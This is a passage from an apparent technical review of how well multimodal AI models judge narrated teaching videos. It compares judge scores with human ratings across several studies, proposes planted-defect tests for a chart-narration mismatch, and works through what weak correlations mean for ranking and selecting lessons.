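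The result also depends on whether the meaning is in the words, the picture or the sound. In *Reading Between the Frames of Multimodal Drivelology*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain the unstated joke or point of 1,000 social media clips. Gemini 3.8 Flash compared the explanations with human ones and scored them out of 12. A system given only the transcribed speech and on-screen words scored 4.00. Six of the eight model set-ups with full picture and sound scored lower, while Qwen3-Omni reached 5.36 in its reasoning mode. The human explanations scored 8.00.

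The words helped a lot because the point of 650 clips depended on the audio alone, mostly speech. Every system did worse on clips whose meaning depended on the picture, although a human annotator didn't. Many lessons also make their argument mainly in the narration, so a text-only judge could rank them quite well overall and still miss fault (b).

### Why the words can win

Training may be part of the reason, since developers commonly build these models by attaching visual and audio components to a language model already trained on a vast amount of text. Text may also be easier to use, because "rises" states a direction, while the model has to work out the direction of a line from pixels. Or the model may register the conflict internally without acting on it. This last explanation has the most direct experimental support, though only in open models.

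Nguyen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Senses Wide Shut*, tested this with 500 movie clips, each one to five minutes long. They wrote ordinary questions about the clips, then changed one detail in each question, for example by calling a maroon shirt blue. The answer options always included "The visual detail in the question is incorrect" and an equivalent for sound. Seven of eight open omni-modal models caught at most 16.2% of the false visual details and 6.6% of the false audio ones. Rewording the prompt, even to warn that the detail might be false, didn't solve the problem.

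Nguyen and colleagues then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to tell the altered questions from the originals. Question wording alone allowed 73% accuracy on the visual questions. After the researchers removed the part of the activations that the wording could predict, the probes still reached 77% to 81%, excluding one model with anomalous readings. So the activations held information about the mismatch that the answers seldom reflected. For sound, the corresponding figures were 65% to 70%, below the 71% possible from wording alone, so the evidence there is much weaker.

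Nguyen and colleagues also used the probe's signal to help choose the models' answers. Average accuracy across true and false details rose from 38% to 53%, which suggests that the information was usable. For seven of the eight models, however, the change worked by making them more likely to reject questions in general, and their accuracy on ordinary questions fell.

A picture can also override sound. Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, took 500 short clips and gave half of them the soundtrack of another clip. When they asked Qwen2.5-Omni to describe what it saw and heard, it scored 60% for describing the sound on the original clips and 23% on the swapped ones. In one example, the model reported the "clear and distinct" sound of a helicopter that was visible but silent. The model's internal activations still contained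 recognisable traces of the right sounds, with a score of 61.4%. Blocking the picture in the model's later layers improved its descriptions of the sound, which is causal evidence that the picture was interfering.

Selvakumar and colleagues suggest that training caused this bias. Of the words Qwen2.5-Omni used for sounds, 85% were among the top three choices of a related model that received only the picture. That fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, and it concerns the balance between picture and sound, not text. These studies provide only indirect evidence that text is easier to use, such as the gain Zou and colleagues got by having the judge write down image details.

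For fault (b), the result could depend on whether the judge receives the narration as a transcript or only as sound. With a transcript, the judge might rely on "rises" and miss the falling line, while with only sound it might describe the line and miss the word. This is a conjecture, because Selvakumar and colleagues mostly tested sounds other than speech, but an evaluator can check it by scoring the same passage with and without the transcript. Judging the picture and the sound in separate passes may help with some models. Qwen3-Omni caught 14.4 percentage points more of the false audio details when Nguyen and colleagues removed the picture.

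### Current models see better, with some errors left

Most of the judges above are well behind the best models of late 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent test of basic perception, with 544 questions that people find easy, 316 of them with images. Of the 18 models tested, the five best answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try.

Their stricter measure requires a model to answer four versions of a question four times each and get all 16 answers right. GPT-6.2 Astra managed this for 90.2% of the question groups about vision, Gemini 4 Carbon for 69.9% and Claude Fable 5.2 for 62.4%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across all the models. The largest single cause, at 31%, was misjudging a position, direction or path, which a judge must get right to detect fault (b). These results overstate how often models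 fail on ordinary images, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. The questions also included no video or sound.

More reasoning effort may not help much with vision. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort increased its strict score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. Failing one version of a question also poorly predicted whether a model would fail the others. A judge that reads a falling line correctly on one chart could still misread one on the next, so a test needs several charts and repeated runs.

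These results make it more likely that a leading model can read a large, clear line chart. They don't show whether it would mark down a lesson for a mismatch it wasn't asked about.

### Planted damage in long videos: SLVMEval

Planting a defect in a video gives the evaluator a known right answer. In *SLVMEval*, Matsuda, Kudo and colleagues (2026) used this method on videos averaging 19 minutes and lasting up to almost three hours. They took videos made by people, each with a detailed written description, and made a separate copy for each of ten kinds of damage, damaging several clips in each copy. The judge then had to choose the better video between the original and a damaged copy. Crowdworkers had removed pairs in which the damage was unclear, so people could easily see the remaining faults.

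The table shows how often GPT-5 and people chose the undamaged video. Guessing would give 50%. For the descriptions column, GPT-5-mini wrote a description of each video, and GPT-5 compared the descriptions.

| Planted damage | GPT-5 with frames | GPT-5 with descriptions | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced contrast | 90.1% | 74.8% | 96.5% |
| Reduced resolution | 85.8% | 46.2% | 91.8% |
| Changed visual style | 88.9% | 81.1% | 95.2% |
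| Replaced background | 98.9% | 83.8% | 95.0% |
| Erased object | 72.0% | 68.0% | 86.6% |
| Changed colour | 84.3% | 68.9% | 96.8% |
| Frozen motion | 35.3% | 43.1% | 95.9% |
| Missing clips | 51.3% | 50.6% | 84.7% |
| Left and right reversed | 59.7% | 47.0% | 88.2% |
| Events out of order | 50.3% | 43.5% | 86.6% |

GPT-5 did well on damage visible in a single frame. It performed at chance when clips were missing or out of order, even though the frames and the written description together contained the evidence. To catch those faults, the judge had to compare events across the video with a text that averaged almost 58,000 characters.

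The frozen-motion result has a different explanation. Matsuda and colleagues froze a clip by repeating its middle frame. The full videos didn't fit into GPT-5's input, so they sent it only the middle frame of each clip that their software detected. GPT-5 would therefore have received almost the same images for the frozen and moving versions. Its score of 35.3% is well below chance, so some other difference between the inputs may have favoured the frozen copies. The score shows little about whether GPT-5 can perceive motion. An evaluator should confirm that a planted defect is still present in the sampled frames before blaming the judge for missing it.

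Judges' accuracy before crowdworkers filtered the test pairs correlated strongly with their accuracy afterwards, so for faults as plain as these, an evaluator could probably produce pairs automatically and check only a sample by hand. A judge that passes such a test may still miss the same damage in everyday use, because choosing the worse of two copies on a named quality is easier than finding a fault in a single lesson without being told what to look for.

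### Building a test for fault (b)

To test for fault (b), an evaluator can make four versions of the passage by changing the narrator's word and the direction of the line. Nguyen and colleagues paired true and false details in a similar way, but changing the picture as well leaves the judge fewer ways to answer correctly without using both picture and sound.

| Narrator's word | Line on screen | Should the judge object? |
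|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | No |
| Rises | Falls | Yes |
| Falls | Falls | No |
| Falls | Rises | Yes |

A judge that relies only on the words must give the same verdict on the first two versions, so it will be right about one and wrong about the other. The same happens with the last two, so its accuracy will be 50%, even if it knows enough economics to find "rises" suspicious. A judge that relies only on the picture will also score 50%. Only a judge that combines the words and the picture can do consistently better.

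These versions are easy to make when software generates the lesson, because the evaluator can change the chart data or one word of the script and render the passage again. The subtitles and transcript must match the new narration. Otherwise the judge could find the error by comparing the texts, without using the chart.

The evaluator can then ask the judge four questions in separate runs: which way the line moves, what the narrator says about inflation, whether the two agree, and what score the passage deserves under the normal prompt. If the judge gets the direction of the line wrong, the likely cause is the frames, their resolution or the judge's perception. If it answers the first three questions correctly but gives the faulty and correct versions the same score, it can find the mismatch but doesn't use it when scoring. Adding an explicit check to the rubric is then worth trying.

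Twenty different passages are a reasonable start. A judge that guessed and never gave ties would have about a 2% chance of scoring the faulty version lower in 15 or more of 20 pairs. The pairs should include both words and both directions, so that a judge doesn't pass just by generally scoring rising lines higher.

The table sets out the other tests alongside this one.

| Test | What a pass shows | What a fail shows |
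|---|---|---|
| Remove the frames: accuracy on the four versions should fall to 50% | The judge was using the picture | If accuracy was already 50%, it wasn't combining picture and words. If it stays high, the text gives the answer away |
| Swap in another lesson's soundtrack: the score for matching narration should fall | The judge notices narration that has nothing to do with the picture | It ignores the sound, ignores the picture, or doesn't use the conflict in its score |
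| Contradict the picture: the judge should object only to the two mismatched versions | It can combine a word with a chart at this level of difficulty | The direct questions are needed to locate the problem |
| Vary the defect's size: detection should improve as the mismatch lasts longer or the line gets steeper | The smallest fault that it finds reliably | It misses faults of the sizes tested, or the sampled frames don't show them |

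In the soundtrack swap, the evaluator also has to replace or remove the old transcript and subtitles. If the video is a lesson on interest rates, a soundtrack from a lesson on volcanoes makes an easy test. A soundtrack from another lesson on interest rates makes a harder one, because the vocabulary fits and only the details are wrong. Even a judge that passes the harder test could miss a single false word, so the swap can't replace the four-version test.

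For the size test, the mismatch could last two, four or eight seconds, first in a short excerpt and then in the full lesson. If detection drops only in the full lesson, the cause is probably length or frame sampling. The evaluator should use the judge's everyday prompt, frame rate and resolution, since the result applies only to that set-up.

Every faulty version also needs a correct counterpart, because a judge that objects to every chart will catch all the planted faults. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 94.0% of the false visual details and 48.6% of the false audio details. But it chose the rejection options too readily and answered only 50.2% of the ordinary visual questions correctly. OmniVinci, an open model, answered 75.4% of those questions correctly but caught only 6.6% of the false visual details.

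## Measuring agreement with people, for text and for video

Planted faults show whether a judge uses the picture and the sound, but not whether its everyday scores match the ones people would give. To check that, an evaluator has to compare the judge's scores with people's scores on ordinary material. Close agreement on text may not carry over to video.

### The same judge on text files and visual files

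The most direct comparison of text and visual material comes from office work, not video. *EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks that employees of an AI company had given to AI agents. A judge running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the files the agents produced, reading some as text and viewing others, such as slides, spreadsheets and web pages, as screenshots. It scored both kinds on the same five qualities, including accuracy and usefulness. People then scored 24 items of each kind.

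| | Text items | Visual items |
|---|---|---|
| Average human score, from 0 to 1 | 0.476 | 0.666 |
| Average Sonnet 4.6 score | 0.504 | 0.492 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.134 | 0.303 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.79 | −0.26 |

The judge ranked the text items much as people did. Its ranking of the visual items had a slight negative correlation with theirs, and it scored those items 0.17 lower on average. Across all 48 items, rho was 0.26, which does not reflect the judge's agreement with people on either type of item.

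Each sample has only 24 items, so each rho needs a confidence interval. Fisher's transformation gives an approximate one by converting a correlation r to z = ½ ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1 ÷ √(n − 3), or 0.22 for 24 items. A rho of 0.79 becomes a z of 1.07. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives 0.64 to 1.50, which converts back to a 95% interval of 0.57 to 0.90. The same steps give an interval of −0.60 to 0.16 for the visual items.

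Sonnet's agreement with people very likely differs between the two kinds of item, since the two z values are 1.34 apart, about 4.3 times the standard error of their difference. The audit doesn't show that Sonnet prefers visual work that people dislike, because the visual interval includes zero.

The format may not be the only cause, because the 24 visual items were different pieces of work from the 24 text items. If the visual items varied less in quality, people's rankings of them would depend on small differences, and any judge would have trouble matching those rankings. Knowing how well people agreed with each other on each kind of item would help to settle this, but the audit doesn't report it.

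### Why agreement between two judges proves little

Zhong's group also had GPT-5.4 rescore the agents' files. Its scores correlated with Sonnet's at 0.92 on 1,853 text cases and at 0.87 on 1,428 visual cases. Without the human audit, the 0.87 correlation would have looked like good evidence that the visual scores were sound.

Two judges can agree closely with each other even if neither agrees with people. If their scores correlate at *a*, and each judge's scores correlate with human scores at *r*, the only constraint on *r* is that *r*² is at most (1 + *a*) ÷ 2. When *a* is 0.87, *r* can be anywhere from −0.97 to 0.97.

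Knowing how well one judge agrees with people narrows the possible range for the other. If the first judge correlates with people at r and with the second judge at a, the second judge's correlation with people must lie within √((1 − r²)(1 − a²)) of r × a. Sonnet's correlation with people on the visual items was −0.26. If its 0.87 correlation with GPT-5.4 also held for those 24 items, GPT-5.4's correlation with people would be between −0.71 and 0.26, and the close match with Sonnet would be a reason to doubt GPT-5.4.

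Judges can agree for several reasons unrelated to being right. They receive the same screenshots and rubric, and their developers probably trained them on similar data. If two judges both favour crowded slides, they will make the same mistakes. The 1,428 cases also came from 32 combinations of models and software, some much weaker than others, and a wide range of quality makes a high correlation easier to reach. Disagreement is more informative, because when two judges rank a pair of lessons differently, at least one must disagree with any person who prefers one of the lessons.

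### Making the comparison fair

To find out whether a judge does worse on video than on text, an evaluator should change only the format. The same judge and the same group of people should rate both the scripts and the finished videos of the interest-rate lesson and others like it, on one scale. No person should rate both versions of one lesson, since remembering the first would affect the second score. The evaluator should report results separately for each criterion, because a judge might rate vocabulary accurately but not chart labels.

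Each result should appear with human–human agreement, calculated in the same way. An easy mistake is to compare a judge with the average of twelve people but compare those people with one another in pairs. This gives the judge an easier target, because averaging removes much of the individual raters' inconsistency.

Suppose each person's score is a shared opinion plus independent random error, and two people's scores correlate at 0.49. A judge that reproduced the shared opinion perfectly would correlate with one person at √0.49, or 0.70, and with the average of many people at nearly 1. A judge that correlated with single raters at 0.60 would therefore exceed the 0.49 between two people but still fall short of the 0.70 a perfect judge would reach.

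Measuring more lessons also gives a more precise estimate of rho. If the measured rho is 0.5, the 95% interval from 24 lessons is about 0.12 to 0.75, so the judge could be nearly useless or good. With 100 lessons, the interval narrows to 0.34–0.63.

### Twelve teaching videos and twelve experts

The EduPanel study used material much closer to the interest-rate lesson. Dong and colleagues chose 12 teaching videos, three on each of four topics in physics, biology, mathematics and computer science. Twelve people with teaching experience scored every video from 1 to 5 on ten criteria before seeing the judge's output. The judge ran on gemini-3-flash and received the video files. It scored each video three times, and the researchers averaged its scores.

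The judge's scores were compared with two sets of reference scores. The first set averages the experts' scores for each item, leaving out the highest and lowest. For the second, a researcher decided each score after reading the experts' ratings, their discussion and the judge's comments. These adjudicated scores differed from the judge's on 47% of the 120 items, so the researcher didn't simply copy the judge, but the scores aren't independent of it.

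The table also includes a second run with a GPT model in place of Gemini. Leniency is the judge's score minus the adjudicated score, so a positive figure means the judge scored too high.

| Judge model | Error against expert average | Error against adjudicated scores | Leniency, visual criteria | Leniency, transcript criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-3-flash | 0.85 | 0.55 | +0.67 | +0.24 |
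| GPT | 0.87 | 1.00 | +0.06 | +0.02 |

Against the expert average, the two models did equally well. The median expert's error was also 0.87 (range 0.58 to 1.00), though the experts had a slight advantage because each had contributed to the average. Against the adjudicated scores, Gemini's error was little more than half of GPT's, probably in large part because the researcher had read Gemini's comments but not GPT's. In some cases Gemini's comments will have improved the reference, as with the misplaced DNA copying that all twelve experts accepted. But 0.85 is the safer measure of how closely the judge matched people.

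Gemini's errors were largest on the three criteria that require seeing the picture: factual accuracy, how well the visuals explain the topic, and visual design. They were among the smallest on topic coverage, examples and pacing. But Gemini could still match people's ratings poorly when the transcript contained all the evidence. Its average error was 0.75 points on attention to prerequisites, which covers fault (d), compared with 0.17 on pacing.

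Gemini was also more lenient on the three visual criteria, scoring them 0.67 points too high on average, compared with 0.24 for the other criteria. GPT's average leniency on the visual criteria was close to zero, so Dong and colleagues conclude that the pattern is specific to Gemini rather than true of automated judges in general. But GPT's errors largely cancelled out in that average. It scored factual accuracy 0.66 points too high, nearly as much as Gemini's 0.83, and the other two criteria about 0.24 too low on average. Factual accuracy is also the criterion most relevant to the wrong axis label and to "rises" over a falling line.

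The samples are small, with 12 scores for each criterion. GPT also received about 48 still frames from each video, while Gemini received the whole file. The ten criteria came from a list of 24. The researchers left out several on which, in a pilot, the judge had given almost every video a top score, such as logical structure, where it averaged 4.9 out of 5. The results therefore provide little evidence about such criteria.

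### What changed when the judge had only the transcript

Dong and colleagues ran the Gemini judge again with transcripts alone. Its error against the adjudicated scores rose from 0.55 to 1.07, and Pearson's r, which is calculated from the scores themselves instead of their ranks, fell from 0.84 to 0.23. Its scores also varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.66, compared with 1.44 for the full judge and 1.22 for the adjudicated scores. Given the spread of the adjudicated scores, assigning every video their average would produce an error of roughly 1.0, so the transcript-only judge did no better than that.

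Without pictures, the judge did badly on visual design, as expected, but its error also rose from 0.42 to 1.19 on the three criteria about fit to the learner (vocabulary, prerequisites and pacing). According to the rubric, the transcript is enough to judge the first two, and the transcript and audio are enough for the third. The rubric may be wrong about this, because a technical term is easier to follow beside a labelled diagram, so a person judging vocabulary may take the picture into account. Another possibility is that the judge scored every criterion more cautiously without the video, which would fit the bunched scores.

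The use of the adjudicated scores as the reference may be a third reason. Replacing Gemini with GPT raised the error against those scores by 0.45 but hardly changed the error against the expert average. Simply moving away from the Gemini run whose comments the researcher had read therefore seems to raise the error against the adjudicated scores. The study reports the transcript-only error only against those scores, so it is unclear how much of the 0.52-point rise came from losing the picture. The bunching of the scores is better evidence that the video mattered, because it doesn't depend on any reference.

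A separate test measured how well the judge adjusts to the viewer. The judge and a group of non-experts scored 32 videos twice, once for a middle-school pupil and once for a first-year university student. Both rated the vocabulary as better suited to the university student, but the judge's scores rose by 1.43 points on average and people's by 0.57. For prerequisites, the increases were 1.47 and 0.57. Across videos, the judge's score changes correlated with people's at 0.41 for vocabulary and 0.20 for prerequisites. For fault (d), this suggests that the judge accounts for beginners' need for more explanation but often disagrees with people about which lessons lack it.

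### Talking avatars and medical demonstrations

Two studies of other kinds of video found weaker agreement. For *Motion-Omni*, Ma, Tao and colleagues (2026) built a system that generates an animated figure with speech and gestures, and planned to have Gemini 3.1 Pro score the results. They tested Gemini on 26 clips that one trained person had also rated, and rewrote the prompt over five rounds. The correlation between Gemini's scores and that person's ratings, averaged across the criteria, reached only 0.05, so they dropped Gemini as a judge and relied on human ratings.

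Agreement was highest for speech quality, with a correlation of 0.32. The correlation was 0.18 for naturalness of body movement, and zero or below for rhythm and for the match between gesture and meaning. With only 26 clips, the approximate confidence interval around 0.32 runs from −0.08 to 0.63, so even the best result could be due to chance. Only one person rated the clips, so there is no measure of agreement between people to show how much agreement was possible.

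The prompt revisions did reduce the number of disagreements of two points or more, from 21 to 10, but a judge can achieve this by moving its scores towards the middle of the scale without ranking the clips any better. Asking Gemini to choose between two clips with the same soundtrack didn't help either; it matched the person's choice on 4 of 13 pairs. Ma and colleagues say that Gemini overrated large movements, which people found exaggerated, and that this bias had more influence on the choice when the sound was identical.

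*REMEDY* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement between people alongside the judge's results. Five video generators made short medical demonstrations, such as chest compressions and injections. GPT-4o answered a checklist for each video based on sampled frames, and the researchers converted its answers to scores from 1 to 5. The table gives the average difference between scores on 450 videos that people also reviewed.

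| Criterion | Human–human | GPT-4o–human | GPT-4o–Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical technique | 0.91 | 1.22 | 1.40 |
| Plausible body movement | 0.92 | 1.71 | 1.41 |
| Professional conduct | 1.12 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Following the instructions | 1.50 | 1.04 | 1.63 |

On the first three criteria, GPT-4o differed from people by 34% to 85% more than people differed from one another. Its scores for movement and professional conduct differed from people's by about 1.6 points, the average difference between two whole numbers picked at random from 1 to 5. On the fourth criterion, following instructions, GPT-4o was closer to the human scores than people were to one another. Reporting only the average of the four criteria would have hidden this reversal.

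Agreement was much higher on whether a video passed every essential item. People agreed with one another on all 450 videos, and GPT-4o differed from them on two. This may be because a single obvious failure fails a video, so two raters can reach the same verdict even if they disagree about every other item. Tan and colleagues don't report how many of the 450 videos passed, so readers can't calculate kappa, and the close match may mean little if nearly all of them failed.

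The judge's averages were also more dependable than its individual scores. In a separate exercise, people ranked the five generators' videos for clinical credibility. GPT-4o's average scores for clinical technique put nine of the ten pairs of generators in the same order as the average human ranking. Each average covered about 900 videos, so many errors on single videos could cancel out.

### A judge that came close to human agreement

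In *AVENUE*, Kim, Jang and Yoo (2026) found a much smaller gap. They studied systems that edit the picture or sound of a short clip on request, for example by adding thunder without changing the picture. Thirteen people ranked the results of different systems for 60 edits, which gave 260 pairs to compare. Five omni-modal models judged the same results on the same criteria.

"Pairwise agreement" in the table is the agreement with each person, computed separately and then averaged. "Agreement with majority" compares either the judge or one person left out of the vote with the majority of the other twelve people. Each judge has the same target as the person it is compared with, as a fair comparison requires.

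| Judge | Kendall's tau | Agreement with majority | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.546 | 79.2% | 71.1% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.353 | 72.5% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.440 | 73.6% | 66.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.359 | 67.7% | 64.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.092 | 64.8% | 60.4% |
| Audio-Visual Flamingo | 0.117 | 58.7% | 56.8% |

On individual pairs, Qwen3-Omni agreed with people 67.0% of the time, while people agreed with each other 71.1% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, so Qwen3-Omni's margin above chance was 81% of the human margin (17.0 points against 21.1). On Kendall's tau, where chance is zero, it reached 65% of the human score. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached between 77% and 81% of the human level on all three measures. The two weakest models reached only about 20% on tau, so the choice of model mattered more than the remaining gap between the best models and people.

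The same model, Qwen3-Omni, gave scores that barely tracked people's in the Omni-Judge study by Liang and colleagues, but its task in *AVENUE* was easier. The judge usually received the original clip and human-checked notes on what should change or stay the same. Some of the editing systems were also plainly worse than others at a given task. An evaluator could give the judge similar notes, for instance on what each chart in a lesson should show.

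Two of Kim and colleagues' choices limit how far their result applies to narrated lessons. They left out clips of speech, so no judge had to compare words with pictures. They also excluded pairs on which a judge gave both clips equal scores and then did not choose consistently when the order of the clips changed. They calculated human agreement on the same remaining pairs, so the comparison is fair, but someone assessing hundreds of lessons would still need a decision on the pairs the judge couldn't settle.

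### When the visual criteria did better

*TheoremExplainAgent* (Ku, Chong and colleagues, 2025) is the study whose videos are closest in form to the interest-rate lesson, and its results suggest the opposite of EduPanel's. It presents a system that makes animated, narrated explanations of theorems, some up to ten minutes long. Twelve science and mathematics students rated 40 of the videos on five criteria, and the study compared their ratings with scores from automated judges. The intervals in the table are Fisher approximations.

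| Criterion | What the judge received | Judge–human rho (95% interval) | Human–human alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and depth | Transcript | 0.14 (−0.18 to 0.43) | 0.45 |
| Logical flow | Transcript | 0.16 (−0.16 to 0.45) | 0.56 |
| Relevance of visuals | Key frames | 0.72 (0.53 to 0.84) | 0.36 |
| Layout | Key frames | 0.42 (0.12 to 0.65) | 0.31 |
| Visual consistency | Short video segments | 0.17 (−0.15 to 0.46) | 0.36 |

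GPT-4o judged the first four criteria and Gemini 2.0 Flash the last. GPT-4o agreed with people fairly well on whether the pictures suited the theorem, but hardly at all on whether the explanation was accurate and logical. The last two columns use different statistics, so the judge's rho of 0.72 with people is not directly comparable with the alpha of 0.36 among people.

Ku and colleagues suggest that a judge may penalise an informal style that people accept. This has some support, as GPT-4o gave ten human-made videos from YouTube an average of 0.70 for logical flow, compared with 0.89 for the videos made with GPT-4o or o3-mini. They also suggest that people notice visual problems easily but struggle to assess a long narration. This fits the data less well, because the students agreed with one another more on accuracy and logical flow than on any visual criterion.

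GPT-4o matched people best on the two criteria for which it received still frames, and poorly on the two for which it received only the transcript. Another possible explanation is that the students had watched the videos, so on the transcript criteria they had information that GPT-4o lacked. If an animation contradicted the narration, a student might mark the explanation down for accuracy while the judge found nothing wrong. If this explanation is right, the result isn't evidence that judges are better with pictures than with words. Running the accuracy criterion again with the frames included would test this by showing whether rho rises.

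Even so, a judge given only the transcript had almost no measurable agreement with people about accuracy, on videos whose narration carries most of the argument. This rules out simply trusting automated judges on the script and distrusting them on the visuals.

### Why good results on answers about videos don't transfer

In some studies that report reliable judging of video, the judge grades written answers about a video that a person has usually already watched. For *When Seeing Is Not Believing*, for example, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 222 misleading videos, some with AI-generated faces or objects and others with scenes cut or reordered. They listed three to five points that were false in each video. AI systems then searched the web for related footage and described what was wrong, and three models voted on whether each description matched a listed point.

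The voting models were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro had also helped to select the videos. The researchers kept a video only if neither it nor GPT-5.5 recognised the manipulation by watching. So Gemini could be asked to confirm that a sentence described a fault it had failed to find in the video itself. The contrast is extreme by design, since many of these manipulations can't be detected without outside footage, but it shows that confirming a written description of a fault and finding the fault in a video are separate abilities.

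For the interest-rate lesson, the equivalent reference note would be "the axis is labelled unemployment but should be labelled inflation". Almost any current model could tell from the text alone that "the chart is mislabelled" partially matches this note. Without the note, the judge would have to read the label, work out what the chart shows and decide that the difference matters.

People also seem to agree more easily about written answers than about finished videos. The two raters in the study by Waheed and colleagues agreed with each other more often than the two who compared finished chart videos for *DATAREEL*. A judge can therefore reach a higher rate of agreement with people on written answers, and comparing that rate directly with one for finished videos would exaggerate how much better judges are at assessing text.

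### How large the gap is, and where it holds

*EnterpriseClawBench* reports the largest drop in rho, from 0.79 for text to −0.26 for visual work, and is the only one of these studies in which the same judge scored both on the same scale. The gap may not be as large for narrated video, because the study covered screenshots of office files, with 24 items of each kind and no human baseline.

The shortfall was usually smaller when researchers compared judges of video with the level of agreement between people. After correcting for chance, the best judges in *AVENUE* agreed with people roughly two-thirds to four-fifths as much as people agreed with each other. The Gemini judge in EduPanel matched a median expert overall. In *REMEDY*, GPT-4o differed from people by anywhere from 31% less to 85% more than people differed from each other, depending on the criterion.

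The direction of the gap between text and video also varies between studies. Gemini was less accurate on visual criteria in EduPanel, while GPT-4o did better on two visual criteria than on the script in *TheoremExplainAgent*. The evidence suggests that a judge's agreement with people on one criterion, or one kind of material, is a poor guide to its agreement on another.

None of these studies used GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2, and stronger perception may have closed part of the gap. None measured agreement on late subtitles or on narration that contradicts a chart. No published agreement figure exists for those faults, so an assessor would need at least three people to rate a sample of the assessor's own lessons.

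## What weak agreement does to scores, rankings and selection

A judge whose scores correlate with people's scores at 0.2 or 0.5 may still be useful, depending on the decision. An assessor might want to find the best of ten drafts of the interest-rate lesson or the worst of 500 finished lessons, and a developer might want to know which of two systems makes better lessons. Simple arithmetic shows how much a given correlation helps in each case.

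### From a correlation to a decision

Assume that human ratings and judge scores both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and correlate at r. Rescale both so that the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The judge's score J is then

J = rH + √(1 − r²) × E,

where H is the human rating and E is random error unrelated to it. For two lessons picked at random, the chance that the judge puts them in the same order as people is

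P = ½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π,

with the angle in radians.

The highest of ten random draws from this distribution averages 1.54, so the draft that the judge scores highest out of ten has an average judge score of 1.54 and an average human rating of 1.54 × r. The table applies the same model to the lessons that a judge scores in its bottom tenth.

| Correlation with people | Random pair in the right order | Gain from taking the judge's favourite of ten | Lessons in the judge's bottom tenth that people rate above average |
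|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56% | 0.31 standard deviations | 36% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.77 | 16% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 1.23 | 2% |

If human ratings had a standard deviation of 0.8 points on a five-point scale, the draft a judge picked from ten would be about one point better than an average draft at r = 0.8, and a quarter of a point better at r = 0.2. Adding drafts does little to make up for a weak judge. Choosing between two drafts with a judge at r = 0.8 gives a gain of 0.45 standard deviations, more than choosing from ten with a judge at r = 0.2.

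Comparing two generators is easier because errors on single lessons partly cancel out when scores are averaged. Suppose one generator's lessons are better by half a standard deviation. With r = 0.2, the judge has a 53% chance of scoring the better generator higher if it scores one lesson from each, and about an 84% chance if it scores 200 from each. This works only if the judge's errors are independent from lesson to lesson and don't favour either generator.

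### Why the overall correlation can mislead

For choosing among drafts, r has to be calculated across drafts of the same lesson. A correlation calculated across drafts of different lessons can be much higher. If a topic is hard to explain, people and the judge may both give every draft of it a low score, which raises the overall correlation without helping anyone choose among those drafts.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured this effect on text. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated with stored reference scores at 0.47 overall but at 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. In the normal model, the correlation equals the share of the possible gain that a judge captures, where 0% means picking at random and 100% means always picking the best answer. The overall correlation would therefore predict a share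 of 47% and the within-prompt correlation 27%, but GPT-5 captured 21%.

Ties probably explain much of the remaining gap. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt received the same score. When answers tie for first place, the choice between them is random.

The simple model works fairly well with the within-prompt correlation. Landesberg also tested five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts. Their within-prompt correlations were 0.23, 0.27, 0.42, 0.47 and 0.70, and the judges captured 19%, 24%, 48%, 44% and 69% of the possible gain, respectively. The best judge was GPT-5.2. But a pilot compared several answers from one generator, which is closer to choosing among drafts of a lesson. There, an overall correlation of 0.70 came with a gain of just 2%, though this figure is very uncertain because the pilot had only 24 prompts.

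A few very bad items also inflate the correlation. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers to the main test, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although it was no better at separating the original four. Including lessons with no sound or the wrong topic in a batch could inflate a judge's correlation in the same way.

### The Teaching Monster Challenge

A 2026 competition shows how a judge performs when the good entries are close together. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Findings of the First Teaching Monster Challenge*, describe a contest between systems that make narrated lessons. Each system received a topic and a description of the learner, and had 30 minutes to produce a complete video without human help. The topics came from secondary-school physics, biology, mathematics and computer science. In the preliminary phase, 77 teams submitted 1,612 videos.

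The judge used a design adapted from EduPanel and ran on gemini-3-flash. It checked each video against a 22-item rubric and gave scores from 1 to 5 for accuracy, teaching logic, fit to the learner, and engagement. Fifty-nine paid raters then compared lessons from the ten systems with the highest average scores. In each of 246 comparisons, a rater watched two lessons on the same topic and chose the one that would better help the specified learner. The organisers converted these choices into chess-style Elo ratings, in which a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of about 64%.

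| System | Judge's average | Judge's rank | Elo from raters (90% interval) | Raters' rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tsunumon | 4.58 | 4 | 1670 (1588–1742) | 1 |
| ScaffoldAI | 4.62 | 3 | 1570 (1459–1669) | 2 |
| OmegaZeroRe | 4.49 | 9 | 1567 (1472–1660) | 3 |
| babyshark | 4.56 | 6 | 1505 (1419–1592) | 4 |
| Phd.ICU | 4.47 | 10 | 1494 (1403–1583) | 5 |
| Softfoundry Facepro | 4.55 | 7 | 1479 (1400–1562) | 6 |
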